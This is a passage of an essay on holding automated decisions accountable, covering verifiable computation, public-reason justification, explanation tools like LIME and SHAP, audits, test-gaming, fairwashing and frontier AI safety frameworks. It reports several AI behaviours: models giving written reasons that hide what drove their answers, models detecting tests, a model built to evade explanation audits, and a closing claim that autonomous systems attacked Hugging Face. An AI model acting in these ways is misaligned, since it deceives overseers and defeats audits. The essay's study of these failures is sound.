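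Researchers can now also prove some facts about training. For models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that each 512-token check takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove, plus roughly two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the model. But if a lender trains a model on records of biased decisions, the model may learn the bias even when the training was done exactly as announced.

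Some systems keep learning while they are in use. If a lender uses one, two applicants with identical finances could get different answers because they applied on different days. Applicants would have good reason to complain that their place in the queue affected the result, even if the lender could say, correctly in a sense, that its policy is the learning method and that it applied this method consistently. It seems better to freeze the model between scheduled updates, publish a commitment to each version before using it, and record which version decided each case. An applicant refused under an old version could then ask for a new decision under the current one.

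Language models create a further difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. Part of this variation is deliberate, since the models usually choose each token partly at random. The company can make these choices repeatable by recording the random seed, as in a lottery.

The rest comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100 after rounding, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and as Solberg notes, the order of the additions can depend on how many requests the computer is handling together. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which token the model chooses, and every later token may then change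 too. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other requests the system was handling at the time.

Solberg removes the variation by rewriting the model to use only whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding. The rewritten model differs slightly from the original. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions had the same most likely next token in 86.3 per cent of positions. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, rewritten versions of two other models scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals. The company must also use the rewritten model for its real decisions, because the proof applies only to that model.

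Song objects that companies want to keep their models as they are, and that a whole-number copy will sometimes give different outputs from the model in use. FlashProve-Next therefore accepts small rounding differences at each step. This is more practical for a company but gives up exact reproducibility.

A simpler option for lending and similar decisions is to use the language model only to extract facts from documents, such as the applicant's income, and to store its answer as part of the committed input. A fixed formula then makes the decision, which anyone with the formula and the input can reproduce exactly. The applicant should see the extracted facts, because the formula will not correct mistakes in them.

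### False inputs, invented entries and bad rules

All these proofs start from the data that the decision-maker committed to, and none can show that the data are true. If a credit agency mistakenly puts a debt in an applicant's file that belongs to someone else with the same name, the lender can still prove that it applied its announced policy to that file. Song likewise does not cover whether the information a model gets from outside tools is true. Applicants therefore need a way to see and correct their data.

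The decision-maker can also invent entries. Suppose the official in the small draw adds five fictitious applicants to the five real ones before she commits to the list. On average, one of the two places will go to a fictitious applicant, and she can give that place to anyone she likes, even though the seed is fair and the proof is valid. Real applicants can check that they are on the list, but they can't easily tell whether the others exist. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out is technically difficult, and they point to methods from secure electronic voting.

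A decision-maker may also bypass the system. Massachusetts alleged that staff at Earnest could override its scoring model, and a proof about the model would not have covered any overrides. A regulator could require a valid proof for every loan and refusal, with overrides recorded as inputs.

A valid proof also doesn't make the rule a good one. Kroll and colleagues say this, and Hart made the same point about Fuller's principles. The Finnish applicant's refusal could have come with a flawless proof that the announced rule was applied.

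## Giving reasons that the people affected could accept

A refused loan applicant may agree that the lender followed its announced rule and still ask why she should accept the rule. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, argued that a decision-maker must be able to justify its system by standards of knowledge and value that all reasonable people in the society could accept. Morley and colleagues built this requirement into their proposal.

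### Whose standards should count

Binns starts by observing that anyone who builds a decision system takes sides on contested questions, some about knowledge and some about morality. For example, online lenders have looked at how fast people scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repayment. A lender that does this assumes that a correlation is a good enough basis for a decision even if nobody knows what causes it. It also assumes that it is fair to judge one person by how other people have behaved. The lender may have made both assumptions without ever discussing them.

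When an applicant asks for a justification, the lender will probably appeal to its own standards, for example that the model predicted past defaults well. She can reasonably reject those standards. Binns argues that accountability becomes a formality if the lender's standards always prevail, but that letting the applicant's standards always prevail would allow anyone with unusual views to veto even the most accurate and careful system. Either way, one side holds the other to standards that the other could reasonably reject. He concludes that the two sides should look for common ground.

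This also limits what the people affected can complain about. Suppose landlords used to favour members of one religion, and a rental agency removes that bias from the data before it trains a scoring model. A member of that religion now finds it harder to get a flat, but she has no valid complaint about this, because religion was never an acceptable reason to favour her. She could still complain if the agency got her income wrong.

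Binns answers two objections. The first is that democratic legislatures have already applied public reason in making the law, so a company only has to obey it. He replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that a company may not notice it is breaking a discrimination law until somebody makes it spell out its goals and their limits. The second objection is that some models are too opaque to account for. Binns thinks people overestimate this problem, since many systems use simple models and researchers have methods for explaining single outputs of complex ones. If a company can say only that a neural network produced the result, its justification may fail. Sometimes a system's purpose matters more than its mechanism, as when a user cares more whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results than how it ranks them.

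He leaves it to equal citizens to work out the shared principles by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit. A company can learn from him what kind of reason to look for, but it has to find the reason itself.

### A drafting test, applied to tenant scoring

One way to look is to write the reason out in full, as if for a letter to the applicant, and then ask:

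1. Does it connect a fact about the applicant to a purpose of the decision? "Your score was 540" does not.
2. Could a sceptical outsider check the factual claims?
3. Could people of other faiths, politics and incomes accept the value behind it?
4. Does it justify so severe a result, when milder ones are available?
5. Would the decision have been different without it?

Suppose a letting agency refuses an applicant because she missed four rent payments last year, and its records show that tenants with such a history fall behind more often. She can check whether she missed the payments, and nearly everyone accepts that a landlord may consider whether a tenant is likely to pay. If a larger deposit wouldn't cover the risk, the agency has given her a reason she could accept.

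A rejected applicant could not accept the reason that they resemble people whom landlords have turned down before. If those landlords rejected people for their religion, a model trained on their decisions may do the same without anyone intending it. Binns points out that putting a bias into code doesn't make it more acceptable.

A harder case is an applicant who has moved four times in five years. Suppose 9 in every 100 such tenants fall behind with the rent, compared with 6 in every 100 who have moved once or not at all. If the agency refuses 100 frequent movers and lets the flats to other people, it avoids three cases of arrears and turns away 91 people who would have paid. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it, and about what the figures mean, since some tenants move because they quarrel with landlords and others because their landlords sell the property.

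The agency can narrow this dispute by comparing frequent movers who have always paid their rent with other tenants who have always paid. If the two groups later fall behind equally often, counting moves doesn't improve on the payment record as a predictor, and the agency should stop using it. If frequent movers fall behind more often, the agency could ask applicants why they moved, or ask for a guarantor instead of refusing them.

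A complaint should meet the same standard. "I was between jobs and have since repaid everything" gives the agency a fact to check and a reason to reconsider, while "My family has always rented in this street" gives it neither.

### Whether an opaque model can pass

The fifth question is easy to answer for a table of points and hard for a neural network, whose developers may not know why an applicant got a low score. Companies often run a second program to explain the score afterwards. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes two popular ones. One of them, LIME, fits a straight-line formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant. But a straight line can match a curve only near one point. If a score rises with the square of the years an applicant has lived at an address, LIME would report a gain of about 2 points a year for someone with one year there and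 6 points a year for someone with three.

The other program, SHAP, divides the result among the factors. Suppose that arrears alone would cost an applicant 10 points, a low income alone 15, and both together 20. Arrears account for 10 points if counted first and 5 if counted second, so SHAP gives the average:

share of arrears = (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5
share of income = (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5

The shares add up to 20, as they should. But an applicant who cleared her arrears would gain only 5 points, because her low income would still lower her score by 15. She could easily misread the 7.5 as the number of points she would gain.

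Researchers disagree about what explainable AI provides. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a person who acts on a model's recommendation often needs to be given reasons for it, because otherwise nobody can properly take responsibility for the decision. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that current methods do not reveal a model's reasons.

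The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure thinks public reason settles whether organisations may use models they can't explain. She argues that people must be able to assess the reasons for decisions that affect their wellbeing, rights or opportunities, so the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify their automated decisions. A common objection is that human minds are opaque too. Maclure replies that this compares a neural network with a lone human brain, whereas judges and officials work inside institutions that make them write down reasons, hear appeals and correct one another.

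Michael Da Silva, who writes on health law and ethics, uses the point about institutions to argue against Maclure. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it works. Patients could accept this because researchers had tested the drug in trials, regulators had reviewed the evidence, and professional guidelines set out when to use it. Da Silva argues that the same institutions can justify at least lower-risk medical AI that nobody can explain. Public reason then requires good reasons for allowing the tool and a chance to challenge them, but not an explanation of how it works. He adds that opaque tools can satisfy accountability for reasonableness, a standard that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for rationing health care. It requires public decisions, reasons that the people affected can regard as relevant, a way to appeal, and enforcement of these three conditions.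 Da Silva also wants stricter testing before sale and regular outside audits afterwards.

The two are closer than they sound, because Maclure also accepts institutional solutions and often trusts them more than technical ones. In medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus on whether explainability is necessary nor a trend over time.

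Da Silva's argument is strong for a tool that detects tumours. The patient and the doctor want the same thing, and a trial can show whether they get it. The argument is much weaker for tenant scoring. The agency refuses an applicant for the landlord's benefit, so she gains nothing from the model's average accuracy. Nobody finds out whether she would have paid the rent, and usually no regulator tests the model before agencies use it. The case for requiring an explanation is much better for a decision like this.

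Even where everyone shares the goal, an accurate model may not improve decisions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI system was right 86 per cent of the time. People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and people who saw the system's answers were right 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the two differed. In another experiment, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates, those with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

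Explanations might help people judge when to rely on a system, but Buijsman concedes that current ones often don't. He proposes instead that organisations use opaque AI only in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. In a letting agency, a model could flag bank statements for a closer look, and an employee could then decide based on the statements themselves.

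Babic and colleagues separate two kinds of reason that this debate tends to mix up. A motivating reason is what led to a decision, and a normative reason is what makes it right. They argue that people can give normative reasons for an opaque system's decisions even though the system can't supply motivating ones. For example, a hospital can defend how its software distributes donated organs by pointing to who benefits and who loses. Knowing how the software works would not be enough to make patients trust it. If an otherwise fair program cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, patients who fully understood the program would trust it less.

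They compare this with the way appeal judges check whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the true motives. The comparison works for the overall pattern of decisions but less well for a single refusal, since an agency that rejected someone for her religion could search her file afterwards, find a late payment and give that as the reason.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

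Another difference between human and automated reasons is that giving a reason can influence a person's later choices. In experiments on "choice blindness", people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it. When the participants chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended, which suggests that their reasons weren't worthless, even though they were explaining a choice they hadn't made.

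A letting agent who tells an applicant "I refused you because of the arrears" takes on a commitment, and colleagues will criticise her if she accepts someone with the same arrears the next day. Her reason may have been inaccurate when she gave it, but it becomes more accurate as she tries to live up to it. Some philosophers call this mindshaping. An explanation program has no such effect on the model it describes. If it reports that the model relied on age when the model used ethnicity, the error will persist until a programmer finds it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* adds that people can often make sense of human decisions because they know the social norms behind them.

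This is a good argument against treating the two kinds of opacity as equal, though it doesn't show that human deciders are better overall. People also absorb prejudices from their colleagues, and an organisation can take on the commitment that its model can't. It could treat each reason it gives as a precedent, look for later applicants with the same record but a different result, and then correct either the reason or the model. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that current AI systems lack the capacity for a sense of justice that Rawls attributed to persons, which is one more reason to expect the commitment from the organisation.

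### Objections to public reason

The argument so far depends heavily on the word "reasonable", which a company could abuse by calling every critic unreasonable. Rawls's test of accepting constitutional democracy is little help in a dispute over rent. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) gives a more general definition. Two people disagree reasonably if both care enough about acting morally and their disagreement is rational, doesn't come from a difference in evidence, and would persist even if both reasoned flawlessly.

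Critics say that under any such definition people can reasonably reject almost every law. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that flawless reasoning is a demanding standard. They argue that even a libertarian who thinks carefully must accept compulsory vaccination in a sufficiently deadly pandemic, because no reasonable view of liberty lets people impose such large risks on others. But nobody reasons flawlessly, so somebody has to guess who would still disagree if they did. A company shouldn't make that guess in its own favour. To dismiss an objection as unreasonable, it should have to identify the mistake or the missing evidence.

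Shared grounds may also fail to settle the hardest cases. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. Differences in income, assets, education and credit history account for the whole gap, but the minority does worse on these measures because of discrimination at school and at work. Some people call the algorithm accurate and therefore unbiased, while others call it biased because it adds to an unjust inequality. The second view relies on contested theories of justice, so Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that regulators and activists may not impose it on the bank, which means that the least demanding theory prevails when reasonable theories conflict.

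This conclusion depends on who has to justify what to whom. If a regulator must justify interfering with the bank, then disagreement protects the bank. But the bank also exercises power over the applicant, and if it must justify its refusal to her, the same disagreement counts against it. This may matter less if she can go to another bank, but that is little help if all the banks buy their scores from the same company. We can't determine from the theory alone which justification comes first.

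Public reason can still rule out bad arguments on both sides. The bank can't say that members of the minority are less honest, and its critics can't dismiss the repayment figures just because they dislike them. If several policies remain, someone with authority has to choose among them. Rawls expected this, and thought that citizens who still disagreed after exchanging public reasons should vote.

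Philosophers also disagree about whether people must share the reasons for a rule or only the rule itself. On the second view, which Gerald Gaus defended, it is enough that a Muslim supports a ban on religious discrimination in housing because of scripture and an atheist supports it because of equality. This view is more welcoming to religious people, who needn't translate their convictions into secular language, but it also gives them more grounds for rejecting a rule, so fewer rules may survive. It also works badly for refusal letters, because a company that may give everyone a different reason can tell each applicant whatever she is most likely to believe. It seems best to let people support a general rule for their own reasons, but to require the company to give the same reason to everyone in the same position when it applies the rule.

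A more basic worry is that a society's shared morality may itself be prejudiced. A few decades ago, most people in many countries would have accepted "the applicants are not married" as a reason to refuse a couple a flat. One critic of Binns therefore argues that each generation needs to audit its moral assumptions, or old prejudices will pass through public reason into new software.

Defenders can reply that the standard is what all reasonable people could accept, including the unmarried couple, not what most people believe. That is right in theory, but a company's staff will find their own assumptions reasonable, so they need to hear from the people those assumptions disadvantage. An auditor of moral assumptions also has to explain to everyone else why an assumption is wrong, using reasons they could accept. The audit is therefore better understood as part of public reason than as a replacement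 for it.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to explain are narrower than public reason but easier to enforce. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what a credit agency must tell a customer who asks about an automated assessment. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her to what extent the result would have changed if her data had been different.

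The court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A member state may not adopt a rule that trade secrets always defeat the customer's request.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles people to reasons when they are refused credit. According to *Towards algorithm auditing*, firms comply by listing reasons, generally no more than four. That suits a simple scorecard, but if a model deducts 3 points for each of 20 factors, four reasons account for only 12 of the 60 points deducted. Other laws require less. *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* warns that a duty merely to label AI output, as in Kazakhstan, can leave people without any account of how that output affected a decision.

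None of these duties requires the reason to be good. In the Svea Ekonomi case, it was discrimination law that made the company's reason unlawful.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticises explanations of the kind the European court suggested, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. These explanations are useful, since an applicant may learn that another €2,000 in savings would change the decision, but they also give the decision-maker power over her. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents they can keep their child if they move house or get mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to ask whether the advice made sense.

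Pamuk instead wants governments to justify the whole system by standards that citizens have set politically, explaining what it is for and how it distributes benefits and burdens. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) similarly proposes that organisations publish a system's goal, a measure of how far the system achieves it, and the evidence. Such a justification would let tenants' groups challenge a rule about frequent movers. It wouldn't help an applicant whose file contains someone else's arrears, so she needs an individual explanation as well.

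### Whether the stated reason is the real one

In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. Pamuk reports about 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Officials at first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. They didn't show the students any evidence or explain how they used the tool, so students couldn't tell which reason to contest.

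Rawls thought that citizens should sincerely believe in the reasons they offer one another. Sincerity matters even when the stated reason is good enough to justify the decision, because people act on the reasons they are given. An applicant who is told that her income was too low may spend a year looking for better-paid work, when the agency actually refused her because of her surname. *AI Explainability Reconstructed* (2023) lists several functions of reason-giving in law, including better decisions, respect for autonomy, due process and stronger authority. A false reason can strengthen the agency's authority while defeating the other three.

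People are not very good at noticing empty reasons. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier to copy five pages. About 60 per cent of people agreed when they heard no reason, and 94 per cent when the person claimed to be in a rush. When the person said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 per cent agreed. With 20 pages, the empty reason had no effect, so people seem to pay more attention when a request inconveniences them more. A refused tenant has a lot at stake, but she usually can't see how the decision in the letter was made. Explanations of AI output carry a similar risk, since *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* cites evidence that they can make users more confident without making their judgements more accurate.

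Language models make it very easy to produce convincing reasons. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave written reasons for A that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in questions and looked at cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. Companies now use newer models, so an agency would have to test its own, but it shouldn't assume that a model's written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

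An agency can check its stated reasons by changing the inputs. It takes a sample of refusals that it blamed on arrears, removes the arrears from the files and runs the system again. If most of the applicants are still refused, either the arrears weren't the reason or a second reason, such as a low income, was enough on its own. Removing both will show which. The agency should also change details it claims to ignore, such as names and birthplaces, and see whether any results change. An outsider should repeat these checks, because a company can build an explanation program that misleads people on purpose.

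Employees need a different check, because a person can't decide the same application twice without being influenced by the first decision. The agency can have them decide a random sample of applications and write down their reasons before they see the model's score. If they refuse far fewer people in this sample than in the rest, the score is probably influencing decisions that their letters attribute to something else.

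## Outside checks and how procedures are gamed

A letting agency can announce a rule, follow it and give every applicant the real reason for its decision, but applicants can't verify most of this themselves, so somebody has to check. Morley and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the work of AI ethics between a company and outsiders. They model these on cloud computing, where a customer can rent bare servers, a finished program, or a platform on which to build its own software.

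| Task | Company does everything | Ethics as a Service | Outsider does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the ethical code | Company | Independent board, with the people affected | Outsider |
| Define each principle for a product | Company | Company, by the board's process | Outsider |
| Choose the tools | Company | Company, from the board's approved list | Outsider |
| Review the product at the three stages | Company | Company | Outsider |
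| Audit the result | Company | Independent board | Outsider |

A company that handles all of its own ethics work can define fairness to suit its product and then certify that the product is fair. But if an outside body makes all the decisions, developers just use the tools they are told to use, with no room to account for context. Ethics as a Service divides the work. For example, an outside board might approve three measures of fairness for lending, and the lender's own team would pick one for mortgages and publish its reasons. The board would then audit both the finished product and how the whole company behaves.

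Morley and colleagues call a board independent if none of its members work for the company. Members still need access to the company's documents, data and code, under a non-disclosure agreement if necessary. This definition leaves out who appoints and pays the members, whether the company can dismiss them, and what happens if it ignores them. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board of outside experts that voted 8 to 4 in 2022 against even a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. The company announced the drones anyway, and paused the project only after nine members resigned.

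### Internal and external audits

Internal auditors can see everything and can step in before launch. Morley and colleagues add that an internal audit makes employees take responsibility for their choices, whereas employees who know that an outsider will judge the ethics of their work may stop thinking about ethics themselves. But internal auditors work for the managers whose product they might delay, and companies have little incentive to look hard for faults in a profitable product.

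External auditors don't work for the company, but they often know much less about the system than internal auditors do. They tend to examine only one part of it, after launch, and the company may withhold data to protect customers' privacy or its trade secrets. They may also lack the computing power to test a large model. Because some systems keep learning in use, Morley and colleagues want continuous checks as well as occasional audits. They accept that this costs money and suggest matching the amount of oversight to the risk.

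An external auditor may also depend on the company it audits for its fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

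The experiment is good evidence that companies shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors. Its repeat measurements would be harder to use in ethics audits. A second auditor can recount how many women a lender refused, but might honestly disagree with the first about whether the lender's reasons were acceptable.

It also matters who picks the files. Suppose a lender's staff secretly override its model in 5 of every 100 cases. An auditor who draws 50 files at random has about an 8 per cent chance of seeing no overrides, and with 100 files the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. If the lender picks the files, even 1,000 of them may contain none. A contract for auditing a lender should therefore settle these points before the work starts:

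1. A regulator or a common fund chooses and pays the auditor.
2. The auditor draws its own sample from all decisions, including those that staff made without the model.
3. The auditor can publish its conclusion without the lender's permission, and can say what the lender made it leave out.
4. A named person must respond to each failure by a set date, and a regulator can act if nobody does.

### Choosing the test after seeing the results

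Companies can also game the tests themselves, by running several and reporting the one they pass. Suppose a bad system has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of ten permitted tests, and that the results are independent. A company that runs all ten and reports the best result has this chance of a pass:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the company has to name one test in advance, the chance is 10 per cent. The board's approved list in Ethics as a Service would therefore give little protection if the company could choose a test from it after seeing the results.

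Real tests are rarely independent. If they all measure nearly the same thing, choosing freely among them adds little to the 10 per cent. But measures of fairness often conflict, which makes the problem worse. In the earlier example with a hundred applicants in each group, a lender that could choose its measure afterwards would pass whether it approved 60 people from one group and 30 from the other, or 45 from each.

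Requiring a system to pass all ten tests would be too strict. A good system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each one would pass all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

Taking the same test repeatedly has the same effect as choosing among tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. Companies could choose which version's score to publish. The ranking measures popularity, but a lender could similarly retrain a model until one version happened to pass a bias test.

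The usual sign of this kind of gaming is a report that gives a good result on a measure the plan didn't mention, or that doesn't say how many tests the company ran. The company can prevent this by setting the measure, the limit, the data and the number of attempts beforehand, with a cryptographic commitment if they must stay secret, and then publishing every result. It may add a better test later if it still reports the one it promised.

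### Narrowing what the procedure covers

A company can pass an honest test by keeping its worst system out of it. This can easily happen under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool picks 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

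The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gave the tool's score the same weight as an interview would apparently need no audit, and outsiders can't see the weights.

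For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other employers had broken the law, a situation they called "null compliance", since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that its tool was out of scope.

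The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the right department. Even a working hotline would have missed many violations, because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them.

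A better law would make every employer above a certain size list its hiring software and publish a reason for each tool it considers exempt. An inspector could then check the reasons, and failing to give one would be a violation. An auditor should also compare the official weights with actual decisions. If the interview officially counts for half but managers follow the tool's ranking in 98 of 100 cases, the interview probably counts for less.

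AI developers can similarly narrow what outside checks cover. Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company uses a model internally, and that many risks depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried a wider scope for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined each participating company as a whole, including its most capable internal models, and designed the exercise to recur on a schedule. A company can't avoid this kind of review by postponing a release, though it can decline to take part.

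### Explanations that hide the rule

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the word "fairwashing" for giving people the false impression that a model respects an ethical value. They showed that a company can do this automatically. Their program searches many short lists of if-then rules for one that mostly agrees with an unfair model's decisions but looks much fairer. The company can then present that list as its explanation of the model's decisions.

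Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them speak a minority language. In both language groups, one applicant in five has missed payments. The lender refuses all of them, and also refuses 40 minority-language speakers who have never missed a payment. It explains that it refuses people who have missed payments.

| | Minority-language speakers | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 |
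| Refusals the explanation predicts | 20 | 180 |
| Actual refusals | 60 | 180 |
| Decisions that fit the explanation | 60% | 100% |

The explanation fits 960 of the 1,000 decisions, and an auditor who sees only that figure may well be satisfied. She would catch the lender if she calculated the fit for each group separately, because all 40 exceptions fall on one group. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this idea in *Washing the Unwashable*. In their experiments, fit differed much more between groups for deceptive explanations than for honest ones, and the detector still worked when the cheating company knew about it. But the auditor needs to know each applicant's group, and a lender might not record its customers' language or may be forbidden to record their race.

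Checking the explanation on new applicants is not enough. In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji and colleagues found that a deceptive explanation can also fit decisions about people the company did not have in mind when building it.

A company can also fool an explanation program that works as designed. LIME and SHAP, described earlier, feed a model many artificial applicants and track how the results change. Some of these applicants are implausible, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a model that detected the artificial cases and decided them without using race, while it decided real cases by race. Volkswagen used the same trick in its diesel cars, whose software detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over.

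Auditors can guard against gaming by making the test look like ordinary use, for instance by submitting realistic applications to the live system without telling the company which ones they are. This is becoming harder with advanced AI models, because a model may detect a test even if nobody programmed it to. Apollo Research lists this ability as one reason why testing only the finished model is insufficient.

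### Rewriting the procedure when it binds

A company that wrote its own procedure can change it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. According to TIME, it dropped this promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy also added duties, including regular public reports on risk.

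In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. This fits procedural regularity better than an unannounced exception would, because outsiders know the condition in advance. But it also means that the least careful company can lead others to loosen their rules.

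Neither change was necessarily dishonest. Morley and colleagues themselves call for periodic review, and a procedure that nobody could amend would soon be out of date. A change is more suspicious if a company weakens a rule shortly before releasing a product that would have broken it, or if the company gives no reason in the new version that would have made sense before the product existed. Companies can protect themselves from this suspicion, and the public from the abuse, by keeping old versions online, announcing changes some months ahead and applying the old rule to systems already in development. Under Ethics as a Service, the company couldn't rewrite the code alone, because the code belongs to the board.

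### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Some American states now turn such promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer chooses them. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

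This is management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, and it gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate than a commitment to ten specific tests. SB 53 also lets a developer make material changes to its commitments if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore apparently weaken a rule, release a model and justify the change a few weeks later.

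In an early dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, and the Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level in case the model acted against its developers' wishes. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI may have meant that all along, but a rule doesn't restrict its author very much if the author can also settle what it meant after a complaint.

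The developer also judges whether its model has reached a threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR later reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

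According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits should help with disputes about whether a company followed its framework, but they will do less about weak frameworks if auditors can check only for compliance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers of frontier models had very little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists several cases from 2025 and 2026. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, and two organisations had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

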